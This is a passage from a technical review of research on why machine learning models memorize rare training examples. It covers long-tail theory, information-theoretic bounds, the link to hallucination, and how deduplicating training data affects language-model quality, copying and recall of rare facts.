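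This result can be roughly compared with the theory. Dividing 2.54 percentage points by 1,015 images gives a loss of at least 0.0025 points per image, or about 1.25/*n*, which is the same order of magnitude as the 0.47/*n* in the Zipf example. The measured loss is expected to be higher than the theoretical one because Feldman and Zhang chose the most influential images.

### What the matched images looked like

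Feldman and Zhang displayed memorized training images beside the test images they influenced most. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same session. More than 80% of the pairs were below 0.4, and most of these were very similar but separately taken pictures.

The near-duplicates weaken the evidence somewhat. CIFAR-100 has many near-copies split between its training and test sets, and memorizing the training copy helps a model classify the test copy whether or not the image is of a rare kind. These pairs are a minority, but they have the highest influence, so their share of the lost accuracy could be larger than their share of the pairs. Repeating the removal experiment on a version of CIFAR-100 without near-duplicates would show how much of the 2.54 points remains.

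The choice of pairs was fairly stable. The researchers ran the procedure twice on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 models each time, and found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs. About 82% of each set also appeared in the other. Other network designs memorized many of the same images.

### Suppressing memorization during training

Removing an image takes away everything a model could learn from it, including patterns it shares with other images. A more direct test would keep the image and stop the model from memorizing it. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They gave each training image a second, random label, one of 100,000 for ImageNet, and added a small layer to predict this label from the network's internal representation of the image. Since the random label is unrelated to the picture, the layer can succeed only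 if the representation identifies individual images. By the end of ordinary training on ImageNet, the layer predicted the random label correctly about 70% of the time.

They then penalized the main network whenever the extra layer succeeded, until that layer did no better than chance. On ImageNet, test accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, it fell with two different network designs. When they trained on smaller portions of ImageNet, the penalty stopped helping, although the networks memorized more. On ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few images, a network trained with the penalty could no longer recognize the rare classes.

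Becker and colleagues suggest that memorization helps when a dataset has too few examples of each kind. When a class has only a few images, the features they share may be accidents of the sample rather than features of the class itself, and a new image is more likely to resemble one particular training image. This explanation is close to Feldman's, and the result for rare classes supports it.

The network that improved on ImageNet had not stopped memorizing, so its improvement is not clear evidence against the theory. The penalty applied only to the last of its 12 layers, and random labels became easier to predict from layers 2 to 6. When the researchers penalized all 12 layers, memorization fell throughout the network and test accuracy did not improve. Their measure also differs from Feldman's score. A network can hold enough information to identify an image without relying on that image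 to predict its label.

### Objections and replies

The simplest version of the model assumes that exactly the same example can occur again. In practice, a training photograph almost never recurs. A classifier altered to mislabel exactly its training photographs would be just as accurate on new ones as before. Fitting a training example can therefore affect accuracy on new photographs only if it also changes predictions for similar examples.

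Feldman deals with this by assuming that a classifier's prediction for a training example is correlated with its predictions for the rest of that example's subpopulation. The extra error from misfitting singletons is then multiplied by a factor $\lambda_1$, which is 1 if the predictions always agree and 0 if there is no guaranteed connection. It equals 1 for a method that copies the label of the nearest training example, if the subpopulations are well separated. He also proves that it is close to 1 for certain linear classifiers on very high-dimensional data. For neural networks he argues only that a connection is likely, so the best evidence is the matched pairs. Most of them had an influence below 0.4, so the connection in real networks is probably far from perfect, and the extra error calculated in the worked example is too high for them.

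Another objection is that rare kinds are more predictable than they are in the model. A classifier trained on thousands of birds may recognize a rare duck as a bird without having seen one before, so it could fit that example without memorizing it. The theorem would still hold, but it would no longer imply memorization. Feldman accepts this, and in his account the need to memorize depends on how uncertain the label is. He adds that even if a simple rule would predict the label, finding that rule may take more computation than is practical. The large gap between training and test accuracy on many datasets also shows that classifiers do not predict many of their training labels from the other examples, so the argument should weaken as that gap narrows.

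In 2017, Arpit and colleagues found that some training techniques reduce a network's ability to fit random labels with little effect on its accuracy on real ones, and concluded that learning doesn't require memorization. Feldman replies that nearly all of their networks must still have memorized many labels, because they fitted the true training labels almost perfectly but had a test accuracy of at most 78%. Only two of the techniques left training accuracy noticeably below 100%, at around 97%. With those two, networks that were worse at fitting random labels were also clearly less accurate on new data.

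Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that the theory does not distinguish valid but rare examples from errors. They want training methods that memorize the rare examples and suppress the errors. They cite earlier work suggesting that valid but rare examples can be recognized by signs such as consistent predictions from different models and little loss of accuracy under adversarial attack (small changes to an input designed to fool a classifier).

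This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only algorithms that have no information about a singleton's frequency beyond the prior. Reliable signs would give an algorithm more information, so it could leave out some of the useless examples with little loss of accuracy, though it would still have to memorize the useful ones. An only moderately reliable sign would be risky, because in the long-tailed example each wrongly rejected singleton would increase the error by about 0.47/*n* on average.

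Memorization may also be more beneficial than the model implies, since the model counts only improvements on other examples of the same kind. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a trained model can make correct predictions on unseen combinations of rare features it memorized separately.

### What deduplication leaves in place

In this theory, memorization is useful because many kinds of item have only one example, and deduplication does not change that. It removes repeated copies of the same item but leaves different examples of the same kind, such as two people's photographs of the same rare duck or two patients' accounts of the same rare disease. Suppose that the 50,000 examples in the long-tailed population came with another 20,000 exact copies, and a program removed every copy. The dataset would still have about 8,500 singletons,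 and an algorithm that guessed on them would still lose about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

More aggressive deduplication could increase the need to memorize. In the Zipf example, about 2,000 kinds appear exactly twice. If a program that compares meanings deleted one example from each pair as too similar, the number of singletons would rise from 8,500 to about 10,500. The deletions would also discard useful information, because a kind that appears twice has an expected frequency of about 1.1/*n*, more than double that of a singleton.

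That second point depends on examples being independent draws from the population, and copies on the web often aren't. If 50 websites paste in the same press release, the 50 copies are weak evidence of how often similar events occur. Removing the duplicates brings the dataset closer to the one in Feldman's model, but removing independently written texts on a rare subject has the opposite effect.

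Like counterfactual memorization, Feldman's score tends to be low for an example with copies in the dataset. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, report an argument that this makes the score well suited to measuring the memorization of rare data. But *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) finds that records with near-duplicates in a language model's training data are much easier to extract than their scores suggest. When a developer deletes all but one copy of a record, the remaining copy's score can therefore rise even as the model becomes less likely to reproduce it.

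## How far the argument reaches from labels to stored text

Feldman's theorem is about labels, which contain very little information. A CIFAR-100 label identifies one of 100 classes and takes about 6.6 bits, while each of the dataset's tiny images takes about 24,600 bits uncompressed. The argument extends to stored passages only if accuracy also depends on detailed information about the examples.

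Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, prove that for some tasks it does. They measure memorization as

$$I(X;M\mid P)=H(X\mid P)-H(X\mid M,P)$$

where *X* is the training set, *M* is the trained model, *P* is the population the examples come from, and *H* is uncertainty in bits. Imagine an observer who knows everything about the population but has not seen the training examples. The measure is the number of bits that the model would reveal to this observer about those examples. General knowledge doesn't count, because the observer already has it.

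### A task that requires storing whole examples

One of their tasks is a simplified version of predicting the next word. The population has *N* kinds of text, each with its own reference string of *d* random bits. Each training example consists of its kind's number, an opening of random length from that kind's string, and the next bit, which is the label. Some of the bits are wrong. In the test, the model gets a new opening from one of the kinds, also with errors, and must predict the next bit.

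If there are as many examples as kinds, and all kinds are equally common, about 37% of the kinds appear exactly once. Brown and colleagues prove that as a learner's error approaches the lowest possible, its model must retain nearly all the sample-specific information in these single examples, including their errors, which are useless for prediction.

The proof begins with singletons, the kinds with only one training example. About 37% of test items come from these kinds, so a learner must do well on those items to be close to optimal.

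The next step treats training as a message between two people. Alice has the only training string of some kind and writes a message that represents the model. Bob gets the message and the opening of a new string of the same kind, and has to predict the next bit. If Alice's string is long enough to include that position, her bit there is his best guess. Otherwise he can only guess at random.

Alice doesn't know where Bob's opening will end, so her message has to prepare him for every position. Suppose he almost always gives her bit when she has one. Someone with only the message could then recover Alice's whole string by asking Bob for the first bit, giving him the answer as an opening, asking for the second, and so on. The message must therefore contain nearly all the information in the string.

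Finally, the proof subtracts whatever the message reveals about the reference string, since that is knowledge about the population. Mostly information about the errors remains. Alice had to include them because she couldn't tell from one copy which bits were wrong. The full bound is

$$I(X;M\mid P)\ \ge\ \frac{s(d+1)}{2}\left[h(q)-h\!\left(\frac{2\epsilon}{s\,\tau_1(1-2q)^2}\right)\right]-n\log_2 N$$

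Here *n* is the number of examples, *s* is the expected number of singletons, $(d+1)/2$ is the average length of an example, *q* is the chance that a bit is wrong, and $\epsilon$ is how far the learner's error exceeds the optimum. As before, $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared once. *h* gives the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes-or-no event with a given probability.

With 10,000 kinds, 10,000 examples, strings of 1,000 bits and a 10% chance of error in each bit, there are about 3,700 singletons containing 1.84 million bits. An optimal learner must retain at least 730,000 bits that are specific to the sample. A learner whose error is 0.1 percentage points above the optimum must retain at least about 600,000. At one percentage point above, the bound is negative, so the theorem constrains only learners that are very close to optimal.

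Another task in the paper is closer to image recognition. Each class of strings has fixed values at a few positions and random values elsewhere, and the learner has to identify a string's class. One example of a class isn't enough to distinguish the fixed positions from the random ones, so the learner has to store a constant fraction of all the bits. With knowledge of the population, a far smaller model that listed only the fixed positions would be enough.

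Brown and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, including neural networks, on artificial data from this task. By choosing inputs and using only the classifiers' responses, they recovered on average more than 97% of the singletons' bits, compared with 50% from guessing. The theorems only set a minimum for how much information a model contains, and don't show that anyone could extract it.

The proofs assume that the kinds are independent, so examples of one kind give no information about another. Language is very different, since a model that has learned English can predict much of a sentence it has never seen. Brown and colleagues expect weaker results to hold without this assumption, as long as examples mix useful and useless details and the learner can't distinguish them.

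### How more examples reduce the need

These results depend on kinds that appear exactly once. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) examine what happens when the learner has several examples of a kind. In their tasks, the learner must decide whether a new point belongs to a particular cluster or to the background. Two points from the same cluster agree only slightly more often than chance at each of their *d* coordinates, but across all the coordinates this is just enough to recognize the cluster from one example.

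A model's information about a new point comes only from the training examples. Because the correlation between points is weak, most of what the model stores about an example is irrelevant to the new point. If at most a fraction $\rho$ of the stored information can be relevant, the model must store at least $1/\rho$ bits for every useful bit. With *n* examples from a Gaussian cluster, $\rho$ is about *n*/*d*, so the model needs about *d*/*n* bits per useful bit. The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

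| Task | Bits the model must memorize | Requirement with four examples, relative to one |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian clusters | *d*/*n* | 1/4 |
| Clusters of noisy bit strings | *d*/*n*, then almost none once *n* is well above √*d* | 1/4 |
| Strings with a few fixed positions | *d*/2²ⁿ, for small *n* | 1/64 |

Simple algorithms come close to these limits. For Gaussian clusters, a learner can average the examples, which cancels some of the noise, and keep only about *d*/*n* of the coordinates. In the task with fixed positions, a random position has the same value in all four examples only one time in eight, so the learner can discard most of these random positions.

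In this theory, ten different pages about a rare subject reduce the need to memorize any one of them, but ten copies of the same page do not, because they all contain the same noise. Removing surplus copies therefore doesn't increase the need to memorize the page.

The requirement falls more slowly than the number of singletons. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common Gaussian clusters and the sample grows from 10,000 points to 92,000. The number of singletons drops from about 3,700 to nine, so the requirement that follows from Brown and colleagues' argument drops to almost nothing. But if each cluster with *n* examples contributes *d*/*n* bits, the total falls by only about three quarters. Feldman and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form, in which clusters with fewer examples contribute more.

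Becker and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network trained on ImageNet-LT. Without memorization, the network could no longer learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while its accuracy on larger classes sometimes improved. The threshold of 80 is specific to that network and dataset, and the experiment's measure of memorization differs from the one in the theorems.

Other learning problems may not require so much memorization. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) cites work on convex optimization, a mathematically simpler class of problems, as a reason not to interpret these results too broadly. Researchers obtained useful guarantees by compressing models with some loss of detail, in cases where the standard measures of memorized information had given none.

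### Combining rare features

Memorizing a rare example can also help with cases that resemble no single training example. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge study a linear model in which the correct answer is the sum of the weights of the features present, some with their signs reversed. A few features are common and most are rare.

Suppose the model has learned from many examples that feature A is worth 2 and feature B is worth 3. One example contains A, B and a rare feature R, and its answer is 9, so R is worth 4. Another contains A and a rare feature S, and its answer is 7, so S is worth 5. The model can now give the right answer, 9, for an example containing R and S, although it has never seen them together.

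This works because each rare feature appeared with common features whose weights the model had already learned. Zhou and colleagues assume that most examples contain at most one rare feature. They prove that if the training answers contain random errors with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error on a combination of *t* features seen once each is at most about $\sigma^2t$, apart from a logarithmic factor and a small error from the other features. If the answers contain no random errors, a model that fits the training data recovers most of the rare weights exactly.

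They also trained small neural networks to add up the digits in three images. Each of ten unfamiliar characters stood for a digit and appeared in one training example. Each test example contained two of these characters. A network that processed each image separately and added the results had a test loss of 0.18 when it fitted the training data almost perfectly. With strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages memorization, its loss was 2.87. A network that processed all three images as one picture had a loss of about 23 either way, so memorization helped only when the design allowed the network to combine what it had learned.

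The test reused the same ten character images, so it doesn't show that the networks would recognize the characters in different handwriting. Strong weight decay may also have harmed the networks in other ways. Memorization can worsen performance on combinations if a rare feature is mislabeled or happens to appear with something unrelated.

In the linear model, the useful part of a rare example is a single number, the weight of its rare feature. The model doesn't need to be able to reproduce the example.

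### Facts seen once and false statements

The best-known theorem about singletons for language models concerns hallucinations, or plausible but false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses the fact as its unit, however a document words it. It considers arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody could work out from other facts.

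The argument starts from the simplest form of the Good-Turing estimate, which uses only the number of items seen once. Suppose ten documents state one fact each. Fact A appears three times, B and C twice each, and D, E and F once each. Three of the ten documents state a fact that appears only once, so the estimate is that about 30% of future documents will state facts missing from these ten.

Kalai and Vempala assume that the model is calibrated, which means roughly that the facts it generates with a given probability are, on average, that common in real text. If 30% of real statements are of facts missing from the training data, a calibrated model must give about 30% of its probability to statements it has not seen. It can't tell the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. With at least 99% probability,

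$$\text{rate of false statements}\ \ge\ \frac{\text{facts seen once}}{n}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\times\text{facts}}{\text{falsehoods}}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

where *n* is the number of documents. For ten documents, the last term is greater than 2, so the bound says nothing. Now take a million documents with 200,000 facts that appear once, a million plausible falsehoods for every fact, and a miscalibration of 0.02. The bound is

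$$0.2-0.02-0.0003-0.007\approx 0.173$$

so at least 17% of the model's statements of this type would be false. This holds even if every training document is true. The bound also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and it describes a model that generates text without a prompt.

Each birthday fact has only 364 corresponding falsehoods, which makes the third term about 0.82 and the bound almost useless. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a related bound that covers birthdays, prompted questions and models that can answer "I don't know". According to the paper, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear once, a model with only its initial training should give false answers for at least 20% of birthday facts.

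The unprompted theorem does not imply that models must get the singletons themselves wrong or that they must memorize them, so it is not an argument for verbatim copying. It uses singletons only to estimate how many facts are missing, and a calibrated model that remembered every singleton perfectly would still state falsehoods at this rate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that only repeated random training documents would make no false statements if the documents were all true, but it would be a poor model of language.

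Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that the argument does not require calibration. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Suppose one in a million unseen statements is true, and each is equally likely to be true. If a model gives 5% of its probability to unseen statements, almost all of that 5% will, on average, go to false ones, whether or not the model is calibrated. More training data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model still makes new statements. But this framework defines a true statement simply as one that belongs to the source of the training data, and it gives the model no way to infer new facts.

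Deduplication can increase the number of facts that appear only once. When copies are not independent, such as a press release pasted into 50 websites, removing the repeats may give a better estimate of how many facts are missing. If 50 people independently state a fact in the same words, removing the repeats makes the estimate too high. Kalai and Vempala mention deduplication as one reason facts may appear only once even in a huge corpus.

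### Retaining a fact and retaining its wording

A fact usually takes much less space to store than the text that states it. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits, while a 50-token passage containing it takes 150 bits at three bits per token. A model could store the date and its link to the person's name but lose the rest of the passage. Wei and colleagues' experiments with reworded biographies showed that models can learn personal details without seeing the same sentence twice.

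This saving isn't possible in Brown and colleagues' next-symbol theorem, because any bit of the string can be tested. The task resembles language model training in that language models also learn to predict every token. However, its test items are noisy copies of the same strings as the training examples. This is a reasonable model of a poem or a statute that people keep quoting in new documents, but a poor one of a private letter, since nobody else is likely to repeat its wording and remembering it would hardly improve predictions of new text.

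A defender of the theorem could reply that the learner doesn't know which passages people will quote again. Feldman's argument about useless singletons would then apply to wording as well, and a learner might have to store the letter to avoid missing the poem. How strong this reply is depends on how often a passage seen once turns up again in new text, and none of these proofs includes an estimate of that for real language. A learner may also be able to tell letters from poems, which would weaken the reply.

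The argument doesn't apply in the same way to heavily repeated text. Someone who knows the population already knows the MIT licence, so they learn nothing new about the particular training set when a model recites it, and Brown and colleagues' measure doesn't count it. Knowing the licence does help to predict new software pages. But if a text has thousands of copies only because of how a developer collected the data, reciting it does little to help predict new text, and none of the theorems requires the developer to keep those copies.

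Model size is another obstacle to applying the theorem directly. By the earlier estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters has room for only about 0.06% of 15 trillion training tokens, so it cannot retain nearly all the information in a large share of its unique text. Either the model is further from optimal than the theorem assumes, or language has enough shared structure that the model would have to retain much less. The experiments in which models rarely recited a long passage after one exposure are compatible with both explanations.

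People who consider memorization necessary can therefore claim that, on some tasks, any nearly optimal learning method must store detailed and partly useless information about rare examples. They have not shown that an accurate language model must be able to recite rare pages. A fact takes far fewer bits to store than its wording, which supports the view that models could avoid verbatim recall, but people who hold that view have no proof that a learner can separate the two after seeing one sentence. If the only sentence about a person gives her birthday, middle name and the street where she grew up, the learner may not know which of these a later question will require.

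## What deduplication does to model quality

Developers deduplicate training data partly to keep models from copying their training text, and partly because they expect better models, since training on the thousandth copy of a page takes time that could go to new text. In most experiments, models trained without the repeats were about as good as models trained with them, or slightly better. Removing repeats sometimes made models worse, mainly when the repeated pages were better than the unique ones.

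### Perplexity and contaminated test sets

Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss per token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. Lee and colleagues measured it for their three 1.5-billion-parameter models and nine smaller ones, three for each version of C4. Deduplication made little difference on validation documents with no near-duplicates, but the models trained on deduplicated data did clearly worse on validation documents with a near-duplicate in the training set. This gap is hardly a loss of quality, because the original models had trained on near-copies of those documents.

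Text from other sources is a fairer test. Removing repeated passages from C4 lowered the large model's perplexity on Wikipedia by almost 3 points. This improvement is probably real, because the small models' scores varied by only about 1 point between runs, but only one large model was trained on each dataset. Each model went through its own dataset about twice, so the improved model also trained on about 7% less text. For RealNews, deduplication would reduce training by about 19%.

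Deduplication also makes test results more reliable. About 4.6% of C4's validation documents and 14.4% of RealNews's had a near-duplicate in the training set. Transformer-XL, trained on LM1B, had a perplexity of 10.11 on validation sentences with near-duplicates in its training data and 23.58 on the rest. Its perplexity on the whole validation set was 21.77, about 8% lower than on the sentences without near-duplicates, making the model look better than it was on new text. Repeated text may also be inherently easier to predict, which would account for some of the gap. This overlap can mislead developers choosing between models, because it favours the one that memorizes more.

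### A small share of text repeated many times

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, measured how much repeated data can harm a model. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiment, 90% were unique and 10% came from a small sample repeated many times. When 0.1% of the data was repeated 100 times, an 800-million-parameter model did about as well on new text as a 340-million-parameter model trained without the repeats (the paper's abstract says 400 million). Leaving out the repeated 10% would have done much less harm.

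Repeating text a few times did little damage, as did repeating a tiny sample thousands of times. The damage peaked between these extremes, at about the point where the loss on the repeated text approached zero, meaning the model had memorized it.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that training rewards the model for giving up general ability to memorize the repeated text. In their rough figures, an 800-million-parameter model has a loss of 2.0 per token and a 400-million-parameter model has a loss of 2.2. If the larger model memorizes the repeated tenth perfectly but becomes as bad as the smaller one on everything else, its average training loss is

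$$0.9\times2.2+0.1\times0=1.98$$

This is slightly below 2.0, so memorizing the repeated text lowers the training loss overall, even though the model gets worse at predicting new text. Text repeated only a few times is too much to memorize in so few exposures, and memorizing a tiny sample takes up too little of the model's capacity to noticeably affect its other predictions.

This explanation fits the pattern, but the model appears to lose more capacity than storing the repeated text would require. The repeated sample contained 100 million tokens, which would take about 290 million bits to store at a loss of 2.0. By the earlier estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, that is only a tenth of what the model can hold, yet the model performed only as well as one less than half its size. Memorization may interfere with other learning in ways that the number of stored bits doesn't measure.

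Hernandez and colleagues found some evidence of such interference. Repetition made their models better at reciting training data, but it weakened their ability to use text in the prompt. Part of that ability comes from induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token in the prompt and predict that the same text will follow. To test it, the researchers gave models the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* 11 times in a row. When 3% of the training tokens were repeats, and the data was repeated the most harmful number of times, models copied from the prompt as badly as models a third of their size. Their loss on new text rose by much less, equivalent to losing at most 15% of their parameters.

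Real datasets aren't divided this neatly into unique and repeated text. The heavily repeated wedding sentence in C4 makes up only about 0.003% of the dataset's tokens, so memorizing it has almost no effect on model quality, but many such passages together can have a larger effect. In FineWeb-Edu, the lines that still had more than 20 copies after MinHash made up about the same share of the text as the repeats in the main experiment, though the number of copies varied widely.

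Fewer repetitions were enough to harm larger models. Extrapolating this trend, Hernandez and colleagues predict that repeating data just twice would significantly harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters if they trained on only 100 billion tokens. They expect less damage in practice because developers train such models for longer.

### Repeating the whole dataset

Repeating the whole dataset a few times does much less harm. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on parts of C4. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained on 44 billion tokens four times had a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens once. This is compatible with the damage Hernandez and colleagues found, since a model has far less opportunity to memorize 44 billion tokens in four passes than 100 million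 tokens in 100 passes.

To predict the value of further repetition, Muennighoff and colleagues estimate how much new text would be equally useful:

$$D'=U+U R^*\left(1-e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

Here *U* is the number of unique tokens and *R* is the number of repetitions after the first pass. The constant $R^*$, fitted to the experimental results, is about 15. Four passes over the same text are worth about as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text, and 16 passes are worth about as much as one pass over 10.5 times as much. With more repetition, the total value approaches but never exceeds about 16 times that of the first pass.

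The formula is also too optimistic, because it implies that extra repetition can never make a model worse. Some models in the study deteriorated during training, including ones trained for 44 epochs. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) replaces the formula with one in which the model still learns from repeated tokens, but repetition also adds a growing penalty for overfitting. The penalty is larger for bigger models and smaller datasets, so four epochs may not be equally safe for every model.

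Muennighoff and colleagues also tested deduplication on 178 billion tokens of C4. They removed every document that shared a 100-character string with another, then trained a 4.2-billion-parameter model for four epochs on the remaining 21 billion tokens. Deduplication did not improve results across 19 language tasks. Repeating the smaller dataset is unlikely to be the reason, because four epochs on ordinary C4 had done no significant harm. The filter was extreme, since it deleted whole documents for sharing about a sentence and removed 88% of the text. Filtering was more effective on a noisier dataset.

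### Why deduplicating across crawls backfired

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) found that deduplicating each web crawl separately produced better models than deduplicating across all 96 crawls, although they had expected more thorough deduplication to produce a better dataset. They first ran MinHash across all the crawls, starting with the newest and working backwards, which left 4 trillion of about 36 trillion tokens. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each version. The models trained on the deduplicated text were barely better than those trained on the original, and much worse than models trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier filtered and deduplicated web dataset. When the team deduplicated each crawl separately, 20 trillion tokens remained and the models matched those trained on RefinedWeb.

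To find out why, the researchers examined a crawl from 2013. Deduplicating across crawls had kept 31 billion of its tokens, because no newer crawl contained near-copies of those pages. They trained one model on this text and another on 171 billion tokens of the removed text, after deduplicating it separately. The model trained on the removed text did better. The kept text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages.

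A useful page may stay online for years and appear in many crawls, while a spam page may appear in only one. Suppose 50 crawls each contain the same 1,000 good pages and 1,000 new spam pages. Deduplicating each crawl separately leaves a dataset that is half good pages. Deduplicating them together leaves 1,000 good pages and 50,000 spam pages, so about 2% of the dataset is good. All the good pages remain, but a training sample of the same size will contain far fewer of them.

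Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can make models worse. They also tried milder ways to deduplicate across crawls, such as keeping one page per web address or one copy of each line. All produced worse models than deduplicating each crawl separately.

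These tests may underestimate the harm from the copies that remain. A page with one copy in each of 100 crawls would appear fewer than two times on average in a 350-billion-token sample of the 20 trillion, but 100 times in a training run on all 20 trillion. Penedo and colleagues also used a simulation to argue that small experiments can hide duplication. The dataset that works best for a short training run may therefore not be the best for a long one.

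### Removing passages instead of pages

Newer experiments suggest that removing repeated passages is more useful than removing whole pages. Wang and colleagues at Tencent trained 30-billion-parameter models on about 295 billion tokens from each of six versions of FineWeb-Edu. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks and separate results for Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the two that test factual knowledge.

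| Deduplication | Average | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond FineWeb-Edu's own | 51.89 | 25.87 | 78.75 |
| MinHash | 51.51 | 27.65 | 77.92 |
| MinHash, then sharded suffix arrays | 52.79 | 28.67 | 78.06 |
| MinHash, then one copy of each piece | 52.14 | 24.32 | 77.36 |
| MinHash, then a variable number of copies | 52.90 | 28.14 | 78.89 |
| Variable number of copies only | 52.92 | 27.01 | 78.06 |

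MinHash alone slightly lowered the average. All four versions with some or all of the repeated passages removed did better than the original. The most thorough removal, which kept one copy of each piece, gave a lower average than keeping more copies of short or uncommon pieces. The differences between the top three versions are too small to rank them, and the best version beat the original by only about one point.

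The researchers saw a larger benefit on web pages containing code. Removing 10.6% of the tokens raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 37.98% to 41.40%. Accuracy on HumanEval+, a test of short programming tasks, rose from 51.53% to 57.06%.

This experiment has the same weakness as FineWeb's. The training run used only about 5% of the original 6.28 trillion tokens, so a page with 20 copies would appear about once. A longer run would include more of the copies, which could increase the benefit of removing them. But a run of several trillion tokens would also have to go through the smallest versions of the dataset several times.

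### Copies as a sign of quality

FineWeb's results gave developers a reason to treat a page's number of copies as a sign of its quality. *FineWeb2* bases how often it repeats a page on how often its quality filters reject pages from duplicate clusters of the same size. It repeats pages ten times if their cluster size has the lowest rejection rate, doesn't repeat them if the rate is above average, and uses a number in between for the rest. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) also describes using a document's number of occurrences, alongside classifiers, as a sign of quality, and reports that repeating high-quality documents improves performance.

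Among the most heavily duplicated documents, the number of copies is a poor guide to quality. *Zyda-2* (2024) reports that the largest clusters mostly contain advertisements, licence templates and other poor material. One cluster of almost a million documents had passed another dataset's quality filter. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open language model, nevertheless gives the highest weight, 10, to documents with more than 1,000 duplicates. This probably does little harm, because such documents make up less than 0.01% of its training mix. The report calls duplication only an indirect indicator of quality.

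Other developers use a quality classifier instead of copy counts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how Reflection, following Olmo 3's approach, divides web text into twenty quality levels and sets a repetition rate for each. Removing accidental copies first lets a developer decide how often the model sees each page. Wang and colleagues' 2023 survey of data management cites work by Tirumala and colleagues in which repeating carefully selected documents worked better than training on new documents picked at random.

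### Recall of rare facts

Removing repeated text could make a model learn fewer facts, since models learn common facts much better than rare ones. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to thousands of factual questions. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, they counted every document that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, correctly answered 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had 10 relevant documents and over 55% of those that had 10,000.

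Questions about rare facts don't seem to be inherently harder, since people who could consult the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4 twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that the documents caused much of the difference in accuracy between common and rare facts.

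None of this shows that removing copies harms recall. The retrained model lost every relevant document, whereas deduplication keeps at least one from each group of copies. The counts also do not distinguish 100 copies of one biography from 100 independently written pages. Wei and colleagues' experiments with reworded biographies suggest that a model can sometimes learn more from varied wording than from exact copies.

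Suppose 100 documents state a fact, and 60 of them are copies of one article while the other 40 are independent. Exact deduplication leaves 41. BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents, so this reduction would lower accuracy by about 4 points if copies were as useful as independent statements, and by less if they weren't. A program that compares meanings could lower accuracy further by deleting some of the 40 independent documents. If all 100 documents are copies of one press release, only one remains, and the loss of accuracy could be large.

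Deduplication can also help a model learn rare facts. In the Tencent experiment, a fact on a single page of the original FineWeb-Edu had about a 5% chance of appearing in the 295 billion tokens used for training. After MinHash reduced the dataset to 1.01 trillion tokens, the chance rose to 29% if the page survived. TriviaQA would mostly not measure this benefit, because many of its questions are about facts with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents.

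In the Tencent results, deduplication did not consistently harm factual recall. MinHash raised accuracy on Natural Questions by 1.8 points and lowered it on TriviaQA by 0.8. Keeping only one copy of each passage gave the worst results on both, which is some evidence that removing every repeated line can remove too much.

A model can also look facts up. When Kandpal and colleagues supplied the relevant Wikipedia paragraph with each question, accuracy was no longer lower for rare facts. When an ordinary search program chose the paragraphs, accuracy improved most on questions about rare facts. *RPDR* (2026), which also uses retrieval, still describes rare facts as a significant challenge for models that rely on their training alone.

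### How often to repeat good text

A developer with too little good text has to choose between repeating it and adding worse text. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, a fourth pass over a page is worth about 85% as much as a new page of the same quality, and a seventh about 69%. Repeating good text is therefore better for model quality whenever the available new pages are worth less than another pass over the good ones.

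Copying increases much faster than these benefits. The table combines the formula with the earlier estimate that each doubling of epochs triples the rate of unprompted copying.

| Exposures | Equivalent exposures to new text | Copying, relative to one exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 9 |
| 7 | 5.9 | 22 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 81 |

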